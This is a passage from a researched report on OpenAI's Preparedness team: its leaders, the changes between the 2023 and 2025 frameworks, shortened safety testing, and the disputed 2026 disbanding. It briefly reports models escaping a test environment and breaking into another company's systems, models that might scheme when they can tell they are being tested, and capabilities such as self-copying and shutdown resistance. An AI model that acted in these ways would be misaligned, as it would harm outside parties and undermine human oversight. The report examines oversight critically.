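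Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, praised most of OpenAI's post but rejected its account of GPT-2 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden leaps, and that OpenAI had already practised iterative deployment by releasing the model in stages and sharing lessons at each one. Many academics in 2019 had thought the fears exaggerated, but Brundage replied that many security experts had thanked the company for its care.

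He was more worried that OpenAI, if it remembered its past caution as a mistake, would demand "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and would otherwise keep releasing models. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, but that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ a lot. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

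Brundage said that if he still worked there, he would be asking why the post was written as it was. Someone inside may have asked, but few people were left who could have corrected the history from memory. The Obsolete Newsletter lists seven authors for OpenAI's 2019 paper on the policy implications of GPT-2, and only one of them still worked at the company after Brundage left.

OpenAI soon had a dedicated team again. In June 2026, four months after news of Mission Alignment's closure, the policy writer Dean Ball announced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would join the company on 6 July to lead Strategic Futures. His subjects would include catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market and relations with governments. He would work on both legislative proposals and governance inside the company, a range close to that of AGI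 Readiness. OpenAI's job listing *Program Manager, Strategic Futures* compares the team to an internal think tank and places the post under Global Affairs. Ball reports to Kwon. He expected his team to work with the executives, the Preparedness team, and technical, legal and policy staff, but didn't mention the board, which Brundage had advised along with the executives.

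## OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2023 to 2025: leaders, rules and testing time

By April 2025 OpenAI's Preparedness team had lost two leaders in less than a year, and the company had replaced the rules that set out the team's duties. Journalists had also reported that testers got a week for one major model and only days for another. The order of events doesn't fit very well with the idea that the leadership changes caused the hurried testing.

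### A team with written duties

OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced the team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its job was to evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion tailored to individuals, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. OpenAI also asked it to write and maintain a policy on developing risky models. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, an OpenAI employee advertising the first vacancies expected the team to be "the main team doing evals, forecasting, and risk assessment for catastrophic risk".

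In the conference talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) explained how the company divided the work. Safety Systems dealt with people misusing OpenAI's products, Superalignment dealt with AI that might harm people of its own accord, and Preparedness tracked what malicious people could do with AI as it improved. He thought the claim that a risk was not real yet needed especially strong evidence, and said anyone making it had "better be very confident", though he admitted that the field had little science to go on. A listener objected that an advisory group made up entirely of OpenAI employees would share the same biases. Mądry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said the company was helping to build a community of outside testers and auditors.

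OpenAI published the policy, its first Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023. It made the team responsible for designing and running the evaluations and for keeping a scorecard of the risk in each field. The team also had to forecast risks and look for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had yet thought to track. It could ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for an urgent review, and it managed the safety drills that SAG was supposed to call at least once a year. The team had to report every month to company leadership, the board and SAG.

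That monthly report let the team reach the directors even when no release was due and nobody had asked a question. Mądry said in his talk that the team was already reporting monthly to the advisers and leadership. But leadership could change how often the team reported, and it isn't clear how long the monthly schedule lasted.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations. He also thought that OpenAI had set its Critical thresholds too high and that the rules would work only if the company honoured their spirit.

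### Changes of leader

Mądry ran the team for about nine months. In July 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had told staff the week before that he was moving to a "bigger role within the research organization", working on AI reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent.

Altman confirmed the move on X on 23 July. He said Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work" (Kaur and Biswas, 2024, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*). Kaur and Biswas also reported, citing The Information, that the researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the team's work.

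CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* noted that the move came less than a week before the senators' letter about OpenAI's safety promises. The move therefore can't have been a response to the letter, and CNBC gave no evidence that OpenAI knew the letter was coming. OpenAI told CNBC that Mądry would still do core safety work. A former senior employee considered the move a serious loss, telling Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

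Weng left the company in November 2024. On 14 April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI, because he wanted to write code again after years in management. His profile listed him as the former head of Preparedness. When Lovely asked OpenAI about the change, a spokesperson said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework and would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity".

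The spokesperson also told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work across several teams, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, and had put all governance under SAG. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led SAG for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". OpenAI was already describing the work as distributed 16 months before the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded the team.

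Agarwal chaired SAG, which was a different job from the one Candela had left. SAG judges the evidence that the testers produce, and its chair can do this well without having any say in how many testers there are or how much time they get. It is unclear who ran Preparedness for the rest of 2025, or whether anyone did. OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness in February 2026.

OpenAI had announced Mądry's appointment itself, but outsiders learned of his removal from a news report, of Candela's exit from Candela's own LinkedIn post, and of Agarwal's role from an answer to a journalist. There was reason to expect more openness than companies usually show when managers change jobs, because OpenAI had presented this team to governments as evidence of its good conduct, and Mądry, as its head, had described its duties to a Senate forum in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*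 (2023). One former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it.

### The frameworks of 2023 and 2025 compared

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025, the day after Candela's post and shortly after Lovely had asked for comment. A likelier reason for the timing is the launch of o3, a major model, the next day. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to keep up. OpenAI also promised a sharper focus on the most serious risks and stronger requirements for safeguards.

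| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | The Preparedness team, by name | "Our team" |
| Regular reports | Monthly, to SAG, leadership and the board | A report to SAG before each covered release |
| What the board receives | Documents, without having to ask | "Visibility into processes", and reports on request |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
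| Fields tracked | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards is Medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
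| Models retrained for a particular misuse | Part of the evaluations | Required in OpenAI's example of releasing the weights |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI deems it warranted and it is feasible |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority |
| A rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may relax its own, on conditions |

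(Effective compute combines raw computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.)

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's attached list of changes, because it was incomplete. OpenAI listed the changes to the levels, persuasion, drills and rivals, but did not say that it had removed the team's named duties, the audit promise, the doubling trigger and the directors' right to receive documents without asking.

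#### From a named team to roles

The 2025 text no longer names the team but mentions a "safety organization leader", who works with SAG to carry out the rules. One practical reason to leave teams out is that a company that reorganises often would otherwise have to keep rewriting its framework. OpenAI's spokesperson presented concentrating governance in SAG as a simplification.

Some of the team's former duties were not tied to a particular release, and those are the easiest to neglect when nobody is assigned to them. SAG still has to recommend longer-term investments that upcoming models will need, but the 2025 text has no monthly forecast. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman said the old version was better on forecasting, but he otherwise found the new one more sensibly organised and "clearly better" overall.

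Neither critic thought that the team had lost real power to stop a release. Mowshowitz wanted Preparedness, SAG, leadership and the board each to have a veto, but in both versions the chief executive could decide without SAG. Stein-Perlman expected OpenAI to do "whatever leadership wants" under either version. The change for the directors may matter more, because a board that has to ask for the papers must already suspect something, whereas it could come across a problem by reading papers it received automatically.

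#### Low and Medium

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI rated each model twice in every field, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release the model if the second rating was Medium or lower. Heron, the imaginary model that SAG rated High in biology, could therefore still have been released. OpenAI would have trained it to refuse dangerous questions and run the same tests again, and the score would have dropped. But anyone with a working jailbreak could still have got the answers, so the second score was poor evidence of what an attacker could do.

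In 2025 OpenAI itself called this approach "flawed" and asked for separate evidence on how well each safeguard works. Stein-Perlman considered this a clear improvement. OpenAI also dropped the two lower levels, which it said had no operational role.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". That promise applied only to a model's rating with safeguards in place. Mowshowitz called the new wording a large retreat from OpenAI's commitments but conceded that it wasn't a functional change, since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once it judged the safeguards good enough. He regretted losing the lower levels because they had given outsiders a scale and a clear chart. Readers of the four-level scale could see a risk category rise from Low to Medium at least one model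 before it reached High. Now that there are only two levels, the first official change of rating comes when the model is already dangerous enough to need special protection.

#### Persuasion and unknown dangers

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said the risks did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many needed a response from society as a whole. It would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigating misuse. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he was still somewhat worried about models' capacity for deception.

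Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people under authoritarian governments.

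Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that would exclude persuasion, the requirement that harm be immediate or beyond remedy. He objected that OpenAI assumes society can notice and correct manipulation, but people whom a model has persuaded may not want to correct anything. The objection is weak for ordinary propaganda, which others can expose, but much stronger for the Critical level in the 2023 text, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could have kept a test for that extreme case and left election campaigns to its usage rules.

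In 2023 OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about how people might misuse its models. Hundreds of people entered, and OpenAI said about 70% of them stressed persuasion. The contest was part of the search for unknown unknowns, which OpenAI also dropped as a formal duty in 2025. Stein-Perlman was glad, because he thought the duty had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Mowshowitz thought the point was to allow for dangers before anyone could name them, and that revising the framework after a danger becomes known is no substitute.

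#### The thresholds themselves

OpenAI also raised some of the thresholds and lowered others. In 2023 a model was Critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025 it only had to do so in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, so a model would reach the level sooner. Astra crossed this threshold in 2026, while OpenAI was preparing another change to the framework.

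In 2025 OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for AI research. A model that could carry out AI research on its own would have met the 2023 definition, and OpenAI gave the example of finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed. The 2025 definition requires either a superhuman research scientist or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), sustained for several months. Mowshowitz worked out that OpenAI would have gone through at least three generations before it could be sure it had met the second test. OpenAI calls that test a lagging indicator, so it isn't meant to give the first warning.

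OpenAI split the old category of model autonomy and continued to closely track only the self-improvement part of it. It demoted nuclear and radiological weapons, along with a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to "research categories", for which it would develop threat models and tests. Mowshowitz accepted the change for nuclear weapons but thought models were too close to being able to copy themselves for OpenAI to stop tracking that ability closely.

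The framework now covers more of the danger that a model might act harmfully by itself, which had been Superalignment's subject in Mądry's division of labour. Stein-Perlman welcomed OpenAI's emphasis on this danger in its own internal use of models, because the 2023 text had only one sentence on alignment. But he considered several of the proposed safeguards inadequate. For instance, he thought testing a model's behaviour can't provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming if it can tell when to behave.

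#### Retrained models and audits

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. This was because a model with extra training in virology, for example, might reveal an ability that clever prompts would miss. OpenAI's 2025 rules mention such training only as an example of testing for models whose weights it plans to release.

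Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but said he was happy overall that it had updated the framework (both remarks quoted by Goldman and Kahn). According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored the promise anyway, along with the one about independent audits. He called the new wording on outside checks "weaker but more honest". That description is fair, but employees and journalists can hold an unkept promise against OpenAI, and the company can avoid that embarrassment by deleting the promise.

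#### Drills and rivals

OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority because it preferred to attack and assess its safeguards continuously, which it called a more durable approach. This red teaming is probably better at finding weak safeguards, but it would not show how executives behave under business or cultural pressure. A drill tests whether the right managers can be reached and whether they will withdraw a popular model. In 2023 OpenAI had wanted drills to build "muscle memory" and to test its responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture".

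The clause on rivals caused a more heated argument. It only lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, and on conditions that include staying more protective than the rival. Goldman and Kahn overstated it when they reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, still saw an accelerating "race to the bottom". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concluded that competition governed its decisions and that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

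Two of the framework's harsher critics defended the clause. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought it was better for the company to promise to disclose lower standards publicly than to lower them silently. Mowshowitz liked that the clause gave OpenAI an incentive to expose a reckless competitor. He wanted OpenAI to name the competitor and a trusted third party to compare the two companies' safeguards. Without that third party, two companies could each accuse the other of weakening its protections first, and both weaken their own.

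### Time to test

#### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was the first big model to go through the 2023 framework. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that some of the safety staff had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

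A representative of the Preparedness team gave the newspaper a more detailed account. He had realised in April that time would be short and had spoken to senior managers, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned SAG that it would have little time to study the results. The representative said the tests took one week, which was enough to complete them, but he accepted that the schedule had been "squeezed" and said the team's feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again."

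OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because it meant a bad result could have changed what the company released. It also suggests that managers were willing to change the model but not the launch date, and it would have helped only with a problem that appeared within the week. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the hurry probably did little harm that time. But staff who complained about the schedule had seen that a launch date could outweigh their objections.

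#### The report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. The story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, according to a summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had worked on GPT-4 for six months but had just days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources said the work had become less thorough and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI.

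The "six months to days" comparison starts with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, before the Preparedness team or its framework existed. GPT-4o, whose tests took a week, is a better baseline for judging the effect of changes to the team. If o3's testers had a few days, they had less time than GPT-4o's testers had a year earlier, but the drop was far smaller than one from six months.

Automation also complicates the comparison. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company said automated tests had made the work more efficient. A computer can run tests overnight that would take a panel of experts weeks, but experts still have to decide whether a surprising result means anything. That work is likely to suffer first when time is short.

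The Decoder also reported that OpenAI had run tests with specialised fine-tuning only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Yet it had promised these tests in its own framework since 2023, and it removed the promise four days after the newspaper's report.

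A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that it later trains further, instead of the version it releases. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical. Outside testers sometimes had to test checkpoints too. METR, a nonprofit that tests models' ability to act autonomously, got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025.

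METR also called its time with o3 short and said it had used only basic tools to get the model to perform. However, All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* includes a correction that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time with o3 than with the earlier o1. METR's account is therefore evidence that outside tests were rushed, but not that they were getting shorter.

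When Lovely asked about the Financial Times story, OpenAI's spokesperson referred him to the new framework, said the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that talk of reduced testing wasn't very fair. The spokesperson gave no figures for how long the tests had taken.

#### Late and missing reports

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It did not publish the tool's safety report until weeks later, according to Obsolete, so customers were using the tool before outsiders could read how OpenAI had assessed it.

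OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. AllSides (2025) quoted a TechCrunch report that the model outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model". On 15 April, when OpenAI announced its new framework, it promised to keep publishing Preparedness findings "with each frontier model release".

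The two statements are consistent, but only because OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models. It had called deep research a frontier model in the safety report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing evaluations of powerful models. Without a card, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran the tests.

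For o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April, OpenAI did publish a card, its first under the new rules. OpenAI reported that SAG had found neither model to be High in any tracked field.

### Whether the changes of leader affected testing

The best-documented case of hurried testing, that of GPT-4o, happened under Mądry. OpenAI released the model two months before reassigning him, so his reassignment and the events after it can't explain the rush. Candela's departure didn't cause the new framework either, since he had helped to prepare it.

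The timing fits better for o3. By his own account, Candela changed jobs about three weeks before mid-April 2025, so the team lost its leader while OpenAI was preparing the launch. A leader with enough standing might have won more time for testing. In April 2024 the team's representative had gone to Murati and obtained a fallback plan, but by spring 2025 Murati, Weng and Candela had all left their posts. The Decoder's account of the o3 tests mentions no similar agreement. Perhaps nobody was in a position to make one, or perhaps the newspaper's sources didn't know about it. Those sources blamed competition, which had also been growing and would have put pressure on any head of Preparedness.

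Outside testing also continued after Candela left. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists tests in partnership with OpenAI on GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, dated 19 November. It is unclear whether Preparedness had a head in those months.

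## OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2026: what changed and what is disputed

OpenAI hired a new head of Preparedness in February 2026 and had moved him to other work by August. In between, it put its safety teams under a vice president who also runs research. OpenAI has confirmed that it merged safety and research but denies the Financial Times report that it disbanded the Preparedness team.

### The search and the appointment

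OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness in late December 2025, at a salary of about $550,000 (Fortune, 2025). Fortune quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, inviting applications from people interested in, among other things, the safety of systems that can improve themselves. It named Aleksander Mądry as the previous head but did not mention his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela.

The job went to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said OpenAI needed strong safety measures because it was working on "extremely powerful models". Scandinaro wrote of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do and little time to do it. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a new coding model had reached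 the High level in its cybersecurity evaluations, so he had urgent work from the start.

Scandinaro held the post for five or six months. A Wired article quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog counted four heads of Preparedness in the three years since OpenAI created the post, presumably Mądry, Candela, Lilian Weng and Scandinaro. Mowshowitz compared the job to teaching Defence Against the Dark Arts in the Harry Potter books, a post that nobody keeps for long.

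### The July merger

On 10 July 2026, Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told staff he was leaving (*OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, 2026). Zeff had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. According to Stan, OpenAI was still looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

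Most of the coverage of the merger is based on that one memo. ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg story that credits Wired throughout, and Gizmodo also relied on Wired. But the memo is good evidence, because Chen confirmed Glaese's new role to Wired on the record.

Chen explained the change by telling staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", which made it harder than ever to coordinate safety work. In his public statement, he said safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

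It isn't clear whether Heidecke left because of the merger. Zeff reported that the departure followed the reorganisation but gave no reason. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, had run safety systems since Weng left in 2024, and had worked there through several major releases.

The merger wasn't a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered its models' involvement on 20 July, at least ten days after Chen's memo. Preparedness reportedly closed at the end of July, after that discovery, so the incident could have influenced the closure.

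### Who reports to whom

Before July, Heidecke ran safety systems, and his work, according to Stan, covered the preparedness evaluations. Scandinaro was head of Preparedness, though it is unclear whether he reported to Heidecke. Glaese worked on the research side.

Under Chen's memo, the safety teams report to Glaese, and Jain runs safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in aidatumpoint, a small newsletter. The source is weak, but the claim is consistent with Chen having announced the change. In August OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

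Suppose a biologist at OpenAI finds that a new model helps beginners much more than anyone had predicted. In June 2026 the biologist could have taken this result to a head of Preparedness who worked only on catastrophic risk. By late August it would have gone to the lead for biological and chemical risks, then to Jain, who oversees safety more broadly, and then to Glaese. This might take no longer, but Glaese would have to weigh a delay for more testing against a research programme she also runs.

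Chen's memo, as Zeff describes it, didn't change the formal route to a release decision, which runs through the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to the chief executive. But managers still have a lot of influence over what SAG sees, because they can decide how many people test a model and when testing has to stop.

aidatumpoint argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. That seems right in general, but it is hard to say how much the structure changed in July. Stan called the merger the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. If Heidecke was already reporting to Chen, the merger put one more manager between the safety teams and the top but took away little independence. If Heidecke had reported directly to Altman, the loss was much larger.

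### The dispute in August

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and moved responsibility for areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*, one of several news items based on the report, gives the same account.

In the same reply to at least two outlets, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson then described the research leaders who report to Jain, "our head of safety", but named only Jain. The spokesperson also left "interim" out of Jain's title, perhaps because OpenAI had made the appointment permanent or just for brevity.

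Engadget and TNW responded differently to OpenAI's denial. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in an update to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) in the early hours of 18 August. It said it understood that Scandinaro was no longer head of Preparedness and that this was "the only change to the team", but gave no source for either point. TNW added a correction about six hours later, admitting that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. However, it left the original article unchanged below the correction and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

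Other accounts still present the closure as fact. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* includes no denial and wrongly calls Denise Dresser, who was chief revenue officer, the chief financial officer. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, also reports the closure, under a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Neither adds its own evidence that the team closed. The dispute is still between one newspaper's report and one company's statement, with some further evidence from Wired's separate reporting on Scandinaro.

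| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness | Not in dispute | Wired and Engadget both reported it |
| Nobody has replaced him as sole head | Apparently accepted | OpenAI described leaders for each subject and named no successor |
| Different people lead the biological and cyber work | Accepted by both sides | The Financial Times and OpenAI both described this |
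| The work continues | Accepted by both sides | The Financial Times reported new owners for it, not an end to it |
| The subject leaders report to Jain | OpenAI's account; no sign that anyone contests it | The spokesperson's statement |
| The subject leaders sit in other, existing teams | Unclear | The Financial Times reported it; OpenAI's statement did not address it |
| The Preparedness team no longer exists | Contested | The Financial Times reported it; OpenAI denied it |
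| The change of head is the only change | Contested | Engadget's unsourced understanding, which conflicts with the Financial Times |

TNW treats the whole arrangement, including the move into existing teams, as undisputed. That goes slightly further than OpenAI, which said whom the leaders report to but not which teams they belong to. TNW's original article also said the decisions rest with people "inside the teams shipping the product", which is hard to reconcile with leaders who report to a head of safety.

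Both sides could be describing the same event. One guess is that Scandinaro's team already consisted of biology, cyber and self-improvement groups, each with its own leader, and that OpenAI then moved him to another job, didn't replace him, and had the three leaders report to Jain. An employee could reasonably say that the team was gone because nobody ran it as a unit any more, and the company could reasonably reply that the same people were doing the same work. This would also explain why Engadget heard that only the head had changed.

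OpenAI has used the word "team" loosely before. In April 2025, more than a year before anyone reported a closure, its spokesperson said that preparedness work was spread across several teams. It would be more useful to know whether the three groups still share a budget and who now combines their findings. If Jain does, OpenAI still has one person with an overall view of catastrophic risk, although Jain also runs the rest of the company's safety work.

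A statement by Micah Carroll, OpenAI's head of preparedness for recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself), is direct evidence that at least one of the groups survives. According to Mowshowitz, Carroll said that his team, which also works on misalignment, was "doing more urgent work than ever" and had never been more empowered. Carroll knows the work first-hand, but he is a current employee defending his own group, and his remark doesn't show that the biology and cyber groups still work with his.

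The vacancy also has a small formal consequence, since nobody can use the head's power to propose changes to OpenAI's governance document until the company fills the post or gives that power to someone else.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The best-documented reason OpenAI has given is that safety should be closer to model development. Chen gave this reason to Wired in July, weeks before the Financial Times story, so OpenAI didn't invent it in response. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later made a similar case. Calcalist quotes him as saying that OpenAI's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

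This explains the July merger well, but it is a less convincing reason to leave Preparedness without its own head. OpenAI could have moved Scandinaro's whole team closer to the model builders and kept him in charge. If coordination was the problem, as Chen's memo argued, a single head for all catastrophic risks would seem to make coordination easier.

OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face incident supports the other side of the argument. OpenAI admitted that an internal team had seen early warning signs in late May, but that the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know their significance. Heidecke still ran safety systems and Scandinaro still ran Preparedness at that point, so having dedicated leaders was not enough to get a warning to the right people. The company has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run, which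 could do more for safety than another reorganisation.

The claim that OpenAI was streamlining has much weaker support. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had described staff cuts as part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock market listing, after Altman told employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. TNW repeated the word but credited Engadget, so the two articles count as one source. TNW also found that nobody appeared to have lost a job, which conflicts with Engadget's account of staff cuts. Engadget later corrected its article, and OpenAI's statement on Preparedness did not mention streamlining.

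Altman also probably did not count catastrophic-risk testing as a side quest. The clearest example of a side quest in the coverage is Sora, the video app that OpenAI shut down. By mid-August, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman was saying that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. But that shift followed the Hugging Face incident, so it is weak evidence of the company's priorities in early July.

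Scandinaro's new job accounts for part of the change. TNW reported that he had stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, which it called a narrower brief but probably a harder one. Altman had mentioned the subject when he advertised Scandinaro's previous post, and it is one of the three fields that OpenAI tracks. Someone with Scandinaro's background might well prefer to concentrate on it, but that would explain only why he left the post, which OpenAI had filled through a public search just months before. It is unclear how his work fits with that of Carroll, whose title covers the same subject.

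### Other explanations

Many reports connected the change to OpenAI's expected stock market listing, which Calcalist said could value the company at around $1 trillion. TNW argued that a company preparing to list has every reason to look lean. The timing fits, but there is little evidence that the listing caused the change. Giving the same people a different manager saves almost no money, and a company about to sell shares also has a reason to avoid headlines about closing its catastrophic-risk team. If OpenAI was thinking about investors, it would have been safer to keep the title and appoint someone to it.

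Axios reported a more specific version of the theory, citing a source familiar with the matter who said Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another source described the departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. Axios counted the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist among the departures, but a plan to win business customers would explain a new chief revenue officer better than the lack of a head of Preparedness.

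Nobody disputes that many leaders left OpenAI in 2026; Business Insider counted twelve executives, according to TNW. The most important losses for catastrophic-risk testing were Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios reported that Agarwal, who had led SAG in 2025, left in July. Scandinaro also moved, so in about a month three people with experience of running or judging these tests had left those roles. Turnover on that scale would make any reorganisation riskier, because new managers have to learn both how the tests work and whom to warn.

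Turnover could also be the simplest explanation for the merger. When the head of safety systems leaves, someone else has to manage the teams, and Glaese was already a vice president who knew the subject. Zeff puts the reorganisation before Heidecke's departure, which counts against this explanation. But executives often tell their managers that they are leaving before they tell their staff, so Chen may have known about the departure before the reorganisation.

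Release pressure is the best supported of the rival explanations, partly because OpenAI's own account includes it. Chen wrote that shorter release cycles were making safety harder to coordinate, and that safety staff needed to be involved earlier to keep up with the schedule. A critic would answer that OpenAI could have slowed the schedule. According to Mowshowitz, current and former employees later told Wired anonymously that competition to ship products had made it difficult to give safety, security and alignment enough priority.

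The employees' complaint shows that safety work was under pressure, but not that OpenAI reorganised to speed up releases. OpenAI was still publishing some unwelcome results. It launched GPT-5.6 in the week of Heidecke's announcement, and Zeff noted that the company said the model showed concerning kinds of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones.

### Reactions

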